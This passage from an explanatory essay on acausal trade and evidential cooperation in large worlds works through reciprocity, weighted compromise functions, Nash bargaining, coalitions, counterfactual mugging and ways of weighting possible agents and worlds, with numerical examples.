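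A rare agent that trades only for advantage will refuse to trade, and the common agent then has no reason to give it anything. Armstrong expects such traders to worsen the double decrease because their refusal removes partners from the network. This lowers the returns for everyone who remains and may lead some of them to leave or give less.

The two agents could still find terms that benefit both. If the rare agent gave only 0.5, it would lose 0.125 and gain 0.145, while the common agent would gain 0.105. But they would have to choose the same revised terms without communicating, and many other revisions would also benefit both.

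### Priority and bargaining power

Rationing by expected return gives the agent a clear order of priority among unequal offers. The agent serves C before B because it expects a greater return from C, and no one has to judge whose goals are worthier.

This view provides no way to choose between counterparties who offer the same return. Suppose the agent will give a total of 1, and eleven identical counterparties each require at least 0.1 before they will cooperate. The agent can satisfy only ten of them, and every choice of ten brings the same expected return. It needs a lottery, or some other rule that doesn't depend on what the counterparties give in return, to decide which one to leave out.

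Reciprocity also doesn't determine how to split the gains from a deal, since Alice and Bob could both gain on many different terms. Treutlein thinks that fairness between two parties means dividing the gains equally or according to differences in power, and that an equal division makes sense only if they share a currency, such as money, that is worth the same to both. Parties with different goals have no such currency, so they are left with dividing the gains by power, which depends on how well each could do without the deal and on whether someone else could supply the same thing. If a counterparty wants a monument built in the agent's region and the agent's neighbours could build it just as easily, the agent can't get much more in return than what makes up for the resources it uses to build it.

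But a player's bargaining power can differ from its contribution, as in another of Treutlein's examples. Three players each get 3 if they pursue their own goals. Players 1 and 2 can cooperate with each other and get 5 each. Player 3 can do very little for either of them, though they can do a lot for player 3. If all three adopt the Nash bargaining solution, players 1 and 2 get about 4.33 each and player 3 gets 5.67, even though player 3 uses all its resources for its own goals. Players 1 and 2 would do better to leave player 3 out, and player 3 would then get 3.

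The reciprocal view supports leaving player 3 out, so it does more than restate what a standard bargaining rule would award. But it favours counterparties that have something to offer. If two counterparties would benefit equally from 10 units and only one can offer anything in return, that one gets all 10. This is good advice for an agent that cares only about its own goals, but it gives the other counterparty no reason to think its claim is weaker, except that it has nothing to offer.

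### When the giver cannot tell who reciprocates

An agent usually can't direct resources to a particular stranger in another universe. It can only serve a goal, such as making art or reducing suffering, which benefits everyone who holds that goal, whether or not they reciprocate. The agent can still estimate what fraction of a goal's holders reciprocate, and give the goal less weight if the fraction is low. Treutlein models this by dividing each type of agent into cooperators and others, and he finds that only the cooperators affect whether a compromise is worthwhile.

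In a very large world, a worthwhile deal stays worthwhile even if few agents cooperate, as long as cooperators are equally scarce on both sides. Suppose that 1,000 distant agents share the agent's goal and 1,000 have a different goal, and that each cooperator gives up 2 units of its own goal to add 10 to the other. If everyone cooperates, the agent's goal loses 2,000 units and gains 10,000. If only one in ten of each group cooperates, it loses 200 and gains 1,000. But if all the agents who share its goal cooperate and only one in ten of the others do, it loses 2,000 and gains 1,000. Doubt about whether the other side will cooperate matters more for Armstrong's two agents because neither has distant copies. A lower chance of a return reduces what each expects to receive, but not what it gives up.

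So the view holds in a weaker form, for goals rather than individuals. The agent gives little to goals whose holders rarely reciprocate, but someone who never reciprocates still benefits if they share a goal with many who do. To exclude that person, the agent would have to predict strangers one by one and find a favour that only those who reciprocate would value.

The holders of a popular goal might then be tempted to stop reciprocating. For an evidential reasoner, refusing is evidence that similar agents refuse too, which would lower the fraction who reciprocate and so reduce the help their goal receives. This reason doesn't apply to an agent whose decisions are unconnected with those of its group. Armstrong imagines a population of humans who all have the same goals and appoint one person to make every decision. By coincidence, that person reasons quite differently from the rest. Distant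 agents can't know this, so they treat humanity the same whatever the person does, and it can be rational for the person to keep everything. But the population can't exploit this by deliberately appointing such a person, because the appointment would no longer be an unlikely accident, and distant agents could predict it.

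## The view that all parties should follow one weighted compromise

On the compromise view, all the cooperating agents maximise the same compromise utility function, each in its own region, whereas a reciprocal agent returns benefits to each counterparty separately. Each agent puts its resources wherever they raise the weighted sum most, so a party with a weight of 0.3 isn't entitled to 30% of any agent's resources.

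The view comes from Oesterheld's proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Treutlein agrees that everyone should maximise the same weighted sum, but he rejects Oesterheld's suggestion for choosing the weights.

### How evidential cooperation works

ECL starts from the size of the universe. By one estimate, based on the curvature of space, the whole universe is at least 250 times as large as the part humans can observe, and it may be infinite. If it is large enough, it contains many civilisations whose members reason much as humans do. An agent may even help someone it knows cannot help it in return, because its choice is evidence about what all these civilisations do, including those that can help it.

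Distant agents have different options, and none of these is obviously the cooperative one. Proponents reply that the agents all face the same abstract choice of whether to commit to serving the combined values of everyone who cooperates. If they reason alike about that choice, it doesn't matter that one of them makes art and another relieves suffering. But they may still disagree about what counts as cooperating. If one agent can do a favour without giving anything up, the recipient may assume that the agent would do it by default, while the agent regards doing nothing for the recipient as the default. Some critics think that agents' situations differ so much that ECL has no practical consequences.

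Evidential reasoning also doesn't determine the terms of the compromise. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium. This is a set of beliefs about how everyone's actions are correlated, under which no agent expects to do better by acting differently. Treutlein proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if every party does at least as well in it as when each pursues its own goals. These outcomes include very lopsided deals as well as fair ones, so the parties need some other way to settle on one.

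### Why everyone needs the same weights

An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can be better off without somebody else being worse off. Agents that use different weights usually fail to reach such outcomes, as the earlier case of Alice and Bob shows. Alice has 10 units of resources, Bob has 5, and an agent who spends x units on Bob's goals gives him √(2x) units of utility.

Suppose Alice spends 1 unit on Bob's goals and Bob spends 3. Alice's utility is then 9 + 2 = 11, and Bob's is √2 + √6, or about 3.86. If each spent 2 units on Bob's goals instead, Alice would still get 11 but Bob would get 4. The first arrangement wastes resources because the two players trade Alice's utility for Bob's at different rates. Alice stops when another unit of utility for Bob would take 1.41 units of her utility, while Bob continues until it would take 2.45. If both stop at the same rate, which is 2 here, no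 such improvement is possible.

Treutlein proves this for any number of parties. Let the compromise function be

W = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is party i's utility and λᵢ its weight. He assumes that each party's total utility is the sum of what it gets from each region. W is then also a sum over regions, so if every agent maximises its own region's contribution, W is as large as it can be. If all the weights are positive, no one can then gain unless someone else loses, because otherwise W could still rise. If two agents use different weights and can trade goals off smoothly, some gain is always left over. (Where options come in lumps, slightly different weights may still lead to the same choices.)

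The assumption about regions excludes some values. Someone who cares about average happiness across the universe can't add up regional contributions in this way, and neither can someone who wants a certain amount of a good to exist somewhere and cares little about any beyond that.

An older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi explains why the compromise should be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. If one policy is at least as good as another for every party, the compromise should rank it at least as high, and only weighted sums always do so. Neither theorem determines the weights.

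### What the weights do to one budget

Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources and follows a compromise function that weights its own goals at 0.5, A's at 0.3 and B's at 0.2. The three goals need separate resources, and a unit is equally useful for each. The best way to divide the budget depends on how quickly additional units become less useful.

| How utility grows with resources | Agent's goals (0.5) | A's goals (0.3) | B's goals (0.2) |
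|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (linear) | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| With the square root | 65.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| With the logarithm | 50 | 30 | 20 |

In the linear case, each unit adds 0.5 to the sum if the agent uses it for its own goals, 0.3 if for A's and 0.2 if for B's. These amounts stay the same however many units the agent has already used, so it maximizes the sum by keeping everything. A and B get nothing, even though their weights are positive.

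With diminishing returns, the agent moves resources between goals until the last unit spent on each adds the same amount to the weighted sum. If utility is the logarithm of resources, the last unit adds λᵢ/xᵢ, where xᵢ is the quantity spent on goal i, so the shares are proportional to the weights. If utility is the square root, it adds λᵢ/(2√xᵢ), so the shares are proportional to the squares of the weights. Squaring the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which exaggerates the differences between the parties.

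As in Armstrong's rooms, the scale of each utility function is arbitrary, so the weights mean nothing until someone fixes the scales. Doubling all of A's utilities has the same effect as raising its weight from 0.3 to 0.6. In the linear case, A would then get all 100 units. In the logarithmic case, A's share would rise from 30 to about 46, while the other two shares would fall from 50 to about 38 and from 20 to about 15.

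### Specialisation across universes

A party that gets nothing from one agent may get a great deal from another. Regions can differ in physical conditions, materials and neighbours, so a goal that takes many resources in one place may take few elsewhere. An agent surrounded by empty space is well placed to help someone who values vast empty places of worship, and one with a dense energy source can help someone who wants as much computation as possible.

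Suppose the agent, A and B each have 100 units in their own region, and all three follow the linear compromise with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table gives the utility one unit of resources produces for each goal.

| Region | Agent's goals | A's goals | B's goals | Goal with the highest weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 1 | 5 | 1 | A's (0.3 × 5 = 1.5) |
| A's | 1 | 1 | 5 | B's (0.2 × 5 = 1.0) |
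| B's | 5 | 1 | 1 | Agent's (0.5 × 5 = 2.5) |

Each region devotes all its resources to a single goal, which is never its owner's. Every party ends up with 500 units of utility, compared with 100 if each had pursued only its own goal. An agent needs to know the weights and how well its own region can serve each goal, but it doesn't need to compare its region with the others.

But specialisation doesn't always make up for a low weight. If a unit in A's region produced only 2 units of utility for B, its weighted return would be 0.4. Serving the agent's goals would return 0.5, so A would do that instead. The agent would get 600, A would get 500 and B would get nothing, although B could have had 100 by keeping its own resources.

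In discussions since late 2025, some proponents have argued that specialisation is the largest source of gains from acausal cooperation, and that a whole universe may end up full of whatever it is best at producing. They put less weight on goods that serve several goals at once, like Armstrong's green staples. It's hard to think of a good that serves both someone who wants as many paperclips as possible and someone who wants as many staples, and proponents disagree about how often rigid goals like these can be combined.

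There are two reasons to doubt that specialisation brings large gains. First, agents get many of their values from their surroundings, so they may usually be better placed to pursue their own goals than a stranger's. Second, one recent critic argues that societies which specialise completely for others' benefit will be rare, because they give up resources that would have helped them survive and spread. This objection seems more serious for a young society with rivals than for one that already controls its region.

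### Ways of choosing the weights

One approach is to normalise the utility functions, putting them on a common scale before adding them. Range normalisation gives each party's worst outcome a value of 0 and its best a value of 1. Variance normalisation, which Oesterheld suggests, scales the functions so that each has the same variance across the possible outcomes. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord support it with a voting argument. If nothing is known about the parties' preferences, equal variance makes each party equally likely to change which option wins.

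Treutlein objects that normalisation can leave a party worse off than it would be with no deal. In his example, player 1 can give up 1 unit of utility to provide player 2 with 3. Player 2 can't help player 1, and its only alternative to its favourite action would hurt both of them. If each does what is best for itself, both get 0. The two utility functions have equal variance across the four possible outcomes, so the compromise adds them with equal weights. The highest total is 2, where player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 3. The two functions also have the same range, so range normalisation gives the same result.

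Player 1 has no reason to accept this. A party bound by a pre-existence deal might accept a loss because it expected to gain before it knew its position. Treutlein replies that even an agent reasoning from that standpoint has some prior beliefs, and must expect to gain given those beliefs. His example is extreme, since no deal could have benefited player 1. But B's loss in the three-region case shows that fixed weights can harm a party even when another deal would benefit everyone.

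Another problem with variance normalisation is that the variance depends on how the outcomes are counted. If the outcome where both players get 0 is listed twice, player 1's variance rises above player 2's, and player 1's weight falls.

Another approach is to weight goals by the number of agents that hold them. Treutlein notes that weighting each type of agent by its probability has a useful consistency property: dividing one type into two with identical goals and options doesn't change their combined weight. But weighting by numbers ignores what each agent contributes. Suppose a thousand civilisations have 1 unit of resources each, and one more civilisation has 1,000. With equal weights and logarithmic utilities, the rich civilisation's goals would get about 2 of the 2,000 units, so it would do better to stay out.

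Weighting by resources removes that incentive, since the rich civilisation would have half the total weight and its goals would get 1,000 units. But the goals of the powerful would then dominate, leaving civilisations with almost nothing almost no say. Treutlein thinks contributions should matter to fairness, and he criticises a standard axiom of bargaining theory because it can treat players equally even if one contributes much more.

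The weights could also depend on how strongly the agents' decisions are correlated. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Lukas Finnveden considers an agent choosing between 1 unit of benefit for a random civilisation's values and x units for its own. Without ECL, the agent should help itself exactly when x is greater than f, the value it places on the other civilisation's unit. With ECL, helping others is also evidence that civilisations in a similar position will help others too. Civilisations whose choices are closely tied to the agent's add more to the case for helping, because the agent has more acausal influence over them, which Finnveden writes as c(i) for civilisation i.

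These influences need not run both ways. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. If each helps whoever has influence over them, Alice helps Charlie, Charlie helps Bob, and Bob helps Alice. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* proposes an algorithm for choosing policies in such unequal situations. It recommends that an agent depart from its own goals only if the agent expects to gain by doing so. Finnveden acknowledges that the algorithm clearly gives the wrong answer in at least one case, and refers readers to Treutlein for the bargaining problem.

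### The Nash bargaining solution

Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome first and work out the weights afterwards. His candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. Among the feasible outcomes that leave no party below its disagreement point, it selects the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ),

where dᵢ is what party i gets without a deal. If any party gained nothing, the product would be zero, so everyone gains whenever that is possible. Multiplying one party's utilities by ten multiplies every possible product by ten and leaves the choice of outcome unchanged, so nobody has to compare utility scales.

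The linear case gives a simple formula for the shares. Suppose three parties can divide a stock of 100 units, and party i would get fᵢ units without a deal. If each party's utility is proportional to its resources, the product of their gains is a constant times

(x₁ − f₁)(x₂ − f₂)(x₃ − f₃).

The three factors add up to 100 minus the total of the fᵢ. A product of positive numbers with a fixed total is greatest when the numbers are equal, so each party gets what it would have had anyway plus a third of the surplus:

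xᵢ = fᵢ + (100 − f₁ − f₂ − f₃)/3.

If nobody gets anything without a deal, each party receives 33.3 units. If they would otherwise get 40, 10 and 0, they split the surplus of 50 equally and end up with 56.7, 26.7 and 16.7. An asymmetric version of the solution raises each party's gain to the power of its bargaining weight, which divides the surplus in proportion to the weights. If no one has a fallback, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 then give 50, 30 and 20 units, whereas the linear compromise with the same weights gave 100, 0 and 0.

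If the agent already owns all 100 units, its fallback is 100 and there is no surplus to divide. It has a reason to give some away only if it gains from what other agents do elsewhere. In the three-region case where B got nothing, the Nash solution gives the agent and A 500 each and B 200, which is more than the 100 each would have alone. The parties can still reach this outcome by maximising a single weighted sum, but B's weight has to be four times as large as either of the others', because B gains 100 and they gain 400 each.

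Treutlein calculates that Alice and Bob should each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goals. Alice then gets about 11.3 instead of 10, and Bob gets 3.84 instead of 3.16.

A distant agent also has to arrive at the same solution independently. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution might serve as a Schelling point, meaning an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it too. It follows from four plausible axioms. Three are Pareto optimality, indifference to utility scales and equal treatment of players. The fourth could be that removing options nobody chose doesn't change the result. Bargaining models in which players take turns making offers also lead to the Nash solution.

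The main alternative to the Nash solution is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Treutlein thinks this handles shared goals badly. Suppose two players have the same goal, a third has a different one, and they have 1 unit of surplus to divide. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to each goal. The Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared goal, because that goal's gain appears twice in the product. So the Nash solution already takes some account of how many players share a goal.

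Treutlein also reports that searches combining the Nash solution with noncooperative bargaining return more than ten times as many papers as similar searches for its rival. He admits that this may be because Nash was more famous and published first. The difference is weak evidence about what economists on other planets would find natural, and he describes inferring their choice of solution from his own as a judgement of psychological plausibility.

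### Coalitions and fallbacks

Parties might still abandon a Nash compromise if some of them could do better together. A deal is coalitionally stable if no group can make all its members better off by leaving, and the set of stable outcomes is called the core. The Nash solution can fall outside the core. In the example of the three players who would each get 3 alone, players 1 and 2 get 4.33 each in the full compromise but could get 5 each by leaving out player 3.

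Treutlein proves that a stable outcome always exists if utilities add up across regions and a group considering whether to leave expects the worst from everyone else. The proof also works if those outside the group may form their own efficient coalitions but don't make threats.

The result fails if a group expects everyone else to pursue their own goals. In another of Treutlein's examples, players 1 and 2 get 5 each by pursuing their separate goals, and player 3 gets 15 because those pursuits happen to benefit it. But players 1 and 2 also share a goal. If they pursue that instead, they get 8 each and player 3 gets 5. No feasible outcome satisfies all three, because players 1 and 2 will reject anything that gives both of them less than 8, and player 3 will reject anything below 15.

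Player 3's fallback of 15 depends on the other two not cooperating with each other, even though they have good reason to. Treutlein takes this as strong evidence that "everyone pursues their own goals" may be the wrong disagreement point, although it's the natural one. He suggests that each party's fallback should be the best it can achieve if the others form whatever efficient coalitions are worst for it. That would lower Player 3's fallback to 5.

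He presents this as a way to guarantee stability, but it doesn't do so in his own earlier example. There, the worst the others can do to a player without making threats is ignore it, so each player's fallback is still 3. The Nash solution gives players 1 and 2 only 4.33 each, and they still do better by leaving. A stable compromise exists, with payoffs of 5, 5 and 3, but the proposed rule doesn't select it.

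The other fallback Treutlein considers, from Nash, is one that players choose to strengthen their bargaining position. In one of Treutlein's two-player games, each player gets 3 in the ordinary equilibrium, but player 1 gets only 2.5 when they bargain from these fallbacks. He doubts that such fallbacks belong in ECL, where nobody makes explicit threats, but he leaves the question open.

### How gains depend on belief

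An agent in a very large world gains from a compromise if the help it expects from agents with other goals exceeds what it loses because agents with its own goals compromise too. Both amounts depend on how common the agent thinks each group is. If it is certain that everyone shares its goals, it has nothing to gain.

Gains fell steeply in Treutlein's earlier figures, to 5% with square-root utilities, because each type of agent thought its own type was more common than the other type thought it was. If both types agree that one makes up three quarters of agents and the other one quarter, the common type gains about 23% and the rare type about 55%. So a minority can do well from a compromise if both types agree on its size.

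When utility is logarithmic, such disagreement harms agents with small budgets more. If each agent has 100 units instead of a billion, the gain under Treutlein's formulas falls from 70% to 17% as the other type's probability drops from 50% to 25%, and it is gone by the time that probability reaches 1%.

All these calculations assume that the agents have the same prior beliefs and know that they do. Treutlein considers this unrealistic for humans and thinks that dropping it could reduce the gains further or make the analysis break down. The agents also need to know something about one another's goals. Oesterheld argues that humans can get at least weak evidence about those goals, and recommends leaving most of the details to better-informed descendants.

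### How much influence an agent can use

An agent whose choices are correlated with those of very many others may be able to use only a small fraction of its acausal influence over them. Suppose that when someone donates out of kindness, her donation is evidence that similar people donate too. She can use this correlation only by thinking about acausal influence, since otherwise she just does what she would have done anyway. But if she donates because of an acausal argument, she is no longer deciding in the same way as people who have never considered one, so her choice is mainly evidence about people who have.

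This would limit the compromise to agents that take acausal reasoning seriously. Everyone else's goals would carry no weight unless some cooperators shared them.

Whether the limit matters depends on how many agents remain. Proponents of ECL illustrate the calculation with invented figures. Suppose there are a million agents, of which 10,000 share a given agent's values. Each can either take $1 for its own values or create $3 to be divided equally among the values of all million. The given agent's choice raises the probability that another agent makes the same choice by 0.2 percentage points if the other agent shares its values and by 0.1 points if it doesn't.

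If the agent takes the dollar, about 20 others with the same values do too, and those values get $21 in total. If it creates the $3, about 20 agents with the same values and 990 with different values do the same, and each contribution is worth 3 cents to the agent's values. The total is about $30, so the agent should cooperate.

Suppose that only one in a hundred agents of each kind reasons acausally, and that the $3 benefits only the values of those who do. Taking the dollar is then worth about $1.20, while creating the $3 is worth only about $0.33, because the agent has too few others to influence. If the population is also a hundred times larger, both values return to the original figures. So in a sufficiently large universe, an agent could lose most of its influence and still have reason to cooperate.

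A larger population doesn't help if the agent has much more influence over those who share its values than over those who don't. In the original example, cooperation stops being worthwhile once the agent's influence over those with other values falls to about a third of its influence over those who share its values. Some people think the difference is at least that large, because they suspect that only near-copies are strongly correlated, or that whatever shapes an agent's values also shapes how it makes decisions. Others think that following the same decision theory is enough for strong correlation, and point out that humans with very different values often agree about decision theory.

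No one has measured this ratio. The Center on Long-Term Risk published Oesterheld's paper, but its *Overview* of work on ECL, which has entries up to 2025, describes ECL as not currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

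## Whether agents that never exist have a claim, and how to weight possible worlds

ECL is a compromise among agents that exist somewhere. An updateless agent may also have reason to include agents that don't exist anywhere, because it judges policies without using what it has learned, including which agents exist. The argument for including them starts from a bet on a coin toss.

### Counterfactual mugging

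Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes an agent who meets Omega, a being that never lies and can predict what anyone would do. Omega has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. She had never heard of the game before the toss, and she will never meet Omega again.

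Now that the coin has landed, paying simply loses her $100. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. If she had known about the game, she could have signed a contract that fined her $1,000 for refusing. Nesov rules that out, so everything depends on how she reasons after the toss.

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, the agent should refuse to pay under both causal and evidential decision theory. Paying can't affect a coin toss that has already happened, and since she knows the coin landed tails, paying isn't evidence of a prize either. Under updateless decision theory, she should pay. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) explains that her decision determines what happens in both a heads-world and a tails-world, and that the two keep equal weights even after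 she learns which one she is in.

In a symmetric version of the game, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who gives weight to the other outcome gains $9,900 every time, and one who doesn't gains nothing. Some people take this as evidence that the first agent is more rational.

Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* propose a rival being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. This is the many-gods objection again, and the answer again depends on the probabilities. If an agent will meet exactly one of the two beings, and p is the probability that it meets No-mega, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better as long as p is below about 33%.

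### A deal made before anyone exists

A coin toss could also decide who exists. Suppose heads produces a civilisation that values music, tails produces one that values gardens, and only one can ever exist. If they could have talked beforehand, they might have agreed that whichever came to exist would also make some of what the other values. If the coin lands heads, the civilisation that values music keeps this agreement by planting gardens for the one that will never exist.

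Both sides could expect to gain from this agreement, since the first few gardens take little away from music and the first few concerts take little away from gardening. But the gardeners would gain only if they care whether a world without gardeners contains gardens, and not if they just want gardens to walk in.

The idea of a pre-existence deal extends an older one in political philosophy. The economists Kariv and Zame describe how John Harsanyi and John Rawls based theories of justice on what people would choose for society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own social and economic positions. In a pre-existence deal, the parties also don't know whether they will exist. Some critics reply that a person has no earlier self that might have become someone else, so there was never anyone behind such a veil to make the agreement.

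*Counterfactual trade* (owencb, 2015) more modestly proposes trading with people in imagined situations close to one's own. Someone might help a neighbour because the neighbour would help them if their positions were reversed. People can picture this reversal more easily with a neighbour than with a stranger in a distant community, so they can be more confident that the neighbour would picture it too. That might explain why people feel weaker obligations to those further away.

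One commenter objects that such a trading partner is imaginary. owencb replies that the partner might really exist elsewhere in a large multiverse, or that pretending to trade might be a workable rule of thumb that leaves real people better off. Under either interpretation, agents that exist nowhere get nothing for their own sake. Another commenter doubts that it always makes sense to imagine positions reversed, since a slaveowner in the early nineteenth-century United States could hardly have been his own slave without being a completely different person.

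A trader may want to include agents that never exist because this enlarges the pool of possible partners, some of whom might accept terms very favourable to the trader as insurance against ending up with too little. But any agent that does exist may have to give up resources and receive nothing, so the terms have to make up for that risk in advance.

### Insurance sold too late

Armstrong rejects the deal in the part of *Acausal trade* subtitled "selling non-existence insurance too late". He agrees that an agent who thinks about counterfactual mugging in advance should turn itself into one that pays, because the commitment is profitable before the toss. But an agent who first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails has already been lucky, and it has no profit motive to undo its luck.

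Existence is a special case because no agent can commit itself before it exists. Armstrong imagines Omega telling someone that there was a 50% chance that a person with radically different values would have been born instead. At no point in their life has the person Omega tells had anything to gain by serving those values. An agent that refuses to serve them also never acquires a reason to change its mind, whereas a causal decision theorist can see that it will do badly in future Newcomb problems unless it changes how it decides.

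He allows for exceptions in which an agent could still gain by giving something up. If someone simulated both possible agents before either existed, the simulations could both gain from a deal, and an agent who might be one of the simulations would have a reason to agree. A large network of agents might enforce the deal against those who refuse it. And if all possible worlds are real, the other party exists in one of them, so for an agent that cares what happens there, the deal is ordinary acausal trade.

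### The updateless reply and Wei Dai's doubts

An updateless agent can reply that the deal doesn't have to be made at any particular time. It chooses the policy that looks best by its prior, meaning the probabilities it would assign before observing anything. Nesov's agent had no chance to commit herself before the toss either. If she should still pay, it isn't enough to object that the musicians couldn't commit themselves before they existed.

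The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent should judge a policy by what it can still gain. Armstrong is right that existing agents can't profit from a deal with agents that exist nowhere. The symmetric game isn't a counterexample, because the paying agent in that game gets real money whichever way the coin lands, whereas the musicians get nothing from gardeners who never live. So someone could accept the lesson of the symmetric game and still refuse a pre-existence deal.

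Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has since become less sure of it. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he lists problems he considers unsolved and says he doesn't know whether the theory is even on the right track. One problem is that the theory assumes agents have no indexical values, such as caring about oneself in particular, but humans seem to have them. A person who cares only about their own experiences gains nothing from a world where they don't exist, so they would have no reason to accept a pre-existence deal even behind the veil.

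Another problem is how much of its knowledge an updateless agent should ignore. Armstrong replaces the coin in Nesov's game with the statement that 17 × 19 = 323. An agent might be unsure of this for a moment, but it seems better to do the multiplication than to commit to paying while unsure. If an agent ignored even what it knows of mathematics, it might have to provide for agents whose existence is logically impossible. According to Dai, it's not clear how to make the most obvious version of this logical updatelessness work.

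### Armstrong's four weighting schemes

If possible agents have a claim, each needs a weight. In the part of *Acausal trade* on decision algorithms, Armstrong considers two possible agents, A₁ and A₂, with utility functions u₁ and u₂. They exist with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and both exist with probability q₁₂. Some online copies of the post have lost its formulas, but its wording and his example for the double decrease are enough to reconstruct them.

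In that example, an agent that has already given x units loses its own units at a rate of x for each further unit it gives, so it stops when x reaches the value it places on a unit for the other relative to a unit for itself.

Armstrong first imagines disembodied souls, one for each utility function, which negotiate before the universe begins. They could agree to weight both utilities equally and maximise

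u₁ + u₂.

Each agent that comes to exist then raises the other's utility by 1 and loses half a unit of its own. This is a problem when one of them is very unlikely to exist. If A₂ has a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing, A₁ still gives up half a unit for it, but if A₂ has no chance of existing, it isn't a party to the deal and gets nothing. An arbitrarily small difference in probability therefore makes a large difference to what A₁ does.

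Weighting each utility by the agent's prior existence probability removes the jump. The souls then maximise

q₁u₁ + q₂u₂,

so A₁ stops at q₂/q₁ and A₂ stops at q₁/q₂. As A₂ becomes less likely, what it gets from A₁ shrinks smoothly to zero. There is no double decrease, because the limits don't depend on whether both agents exist.

Armstrong then restricts the deal to agents that exist. Let I₁ be 1 if A₁ exists at some point and 0 if it never does, and define I₂ in the same way. The agents maximise

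I₁u₁ + I₂u₂.

If A₁ exists, it knows that its own utility counts, but A₂'s counts only if A₂ also exists. The probability of that is q₁₂/q₁, so A₁ stops at q₁₂/q₁. Likewise, A₂ stops at q₁₂/q₂. If the two agents are equally likely to exist and their existence is independent, this gives the double decrease.

The agents could also multiply these terms by the prior probabilities and maximise

q₁I₁u₁ + q₂I₂u₂.

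A₁ then stops at q₂q₁₂/q₁² and A₂ at q₁q₁₂/q₂². An unlikely agent gets less because others doubt that it exists and because its utility has a lower weight even if it does. Armstrong notes that this improves the position of the agents most likely to exist.

### A likely agent and an unlikely one

Suppose A₁ exists with probability 0.8 and A₂ with probability 0.2. If the two are independent, both exist with probability 0.16. If they are mutually exclusive, that probability is zero, and exactly one of them exists because 0.8 and 0.2 add up to 1. The last two columns show how far A₁ and A₂, respectively, raise the other's utility before stopping.

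| The agents maximise | A₁ stops at | A₂ stops at | Independent | Mutually exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ + u₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| q₁u₁ + q₂u₂ | q₂/q₁ | q₁/q₂ | 0.25 and 4 | 0.25 and 4 |
| I₁u₁ + I₂u₂ | q₁₂/q₁ | q₁₂/q₂ | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 and 0 |
| q₁I₁u₁ + q₂I₂u₂ | q₂q₁₂/q₁² | q₁q₁₂/q₂² | 0.05 and 3.2 | 0 and 0 |

The two sides of the dispute differ in the mutually exclusive case. Agents that count only existing parties give nothing, while agents bound by the souls' agreement give as much as they did in the independent case. With prior weights, A₁ loses about 0.03 units for the sake of an agent that doesn't exist. If A₂ exists instead, it loses 8 units to raise u₁ by 4.

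The souls might not accept these terms. The following calculation uses Armstrong's cost curve but isn't his. Under equal weights, A₂ exists with a probability of 0.2 and then adds 1 to u₁, while A₁ exists with a probability of 0.8 and then gives up 0.5 of u₁. The expected change in u₁ is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2, so A₁'s soul would reject equal weights. The expected change in u₂ is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.7. Under prior weights, u₁ gains about 0.78 and u₂ loses 1.4, so A₂'s soul would reject them.

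Terms in between can benefit both. If the souls weight u₁ and u₂ in the ratio 5 to 3, A₁ gives 0.6 and A₂ gives 1.67. Before anyone exists, u₁ gains about 0.19 in expectation and u₂ about 0.20, whether or not the agents can coexist. So a pre-existence deal between mutually exclusive agents can benefit both souls, as the updateless argument requires. But weighting each agent by its probability of existing doesn't guarantee such a deal.

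### Measures over possible worlds

All of this assumes that the parties know how likely each agent is to exist. To assign a probability to every possible agent's existence, they need a measure, which is a rule for weighting each possible world or agent so that the total weight is finite.

Quantum mechanics provides a way to weight some possible worlds. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Each branch has a weight equal to the squared magnitude of a number called its amplitude, and the weights add up to 1. A fair quantum coin produces a heads branch and a tails branch, each with a weight of 1/2. The branch in which ten such coins all land heads has a weight of 1/1,024.

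If Omega used a quantum coin and the many-worlds interpretation is true, a version of the agent exists in the heads branch and can receive the $10,000. Paying is then a transfer between people who exist, which Armstrong would count as ordinary acausal trade. Nesov rules out this case by supposing that the coin lands the same way in nearly every branch.

Branch weights can determine whether paying is worthwhile. Suppose Omega offers the $10,000 only if several quantum coins all land heads, and asks for $100 otherwise. With six coins, the winning branch has a weight of 1/64, and a policy of paying is worth about $58. With seven, the weight is 1/128, and the policy loses about $21.

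Branch weights don't cover worlds with different physical laws. One way to include those worlds is to weight each world by the length of its description. Ray Solomonoff developed a prior of this kind in the 1960s. It gives a computer program L bits long a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, and a world's weight is the sum of the weights of all the programs that generate it. The shortest programs contribute most, because adding ten bits to a program cuts its weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

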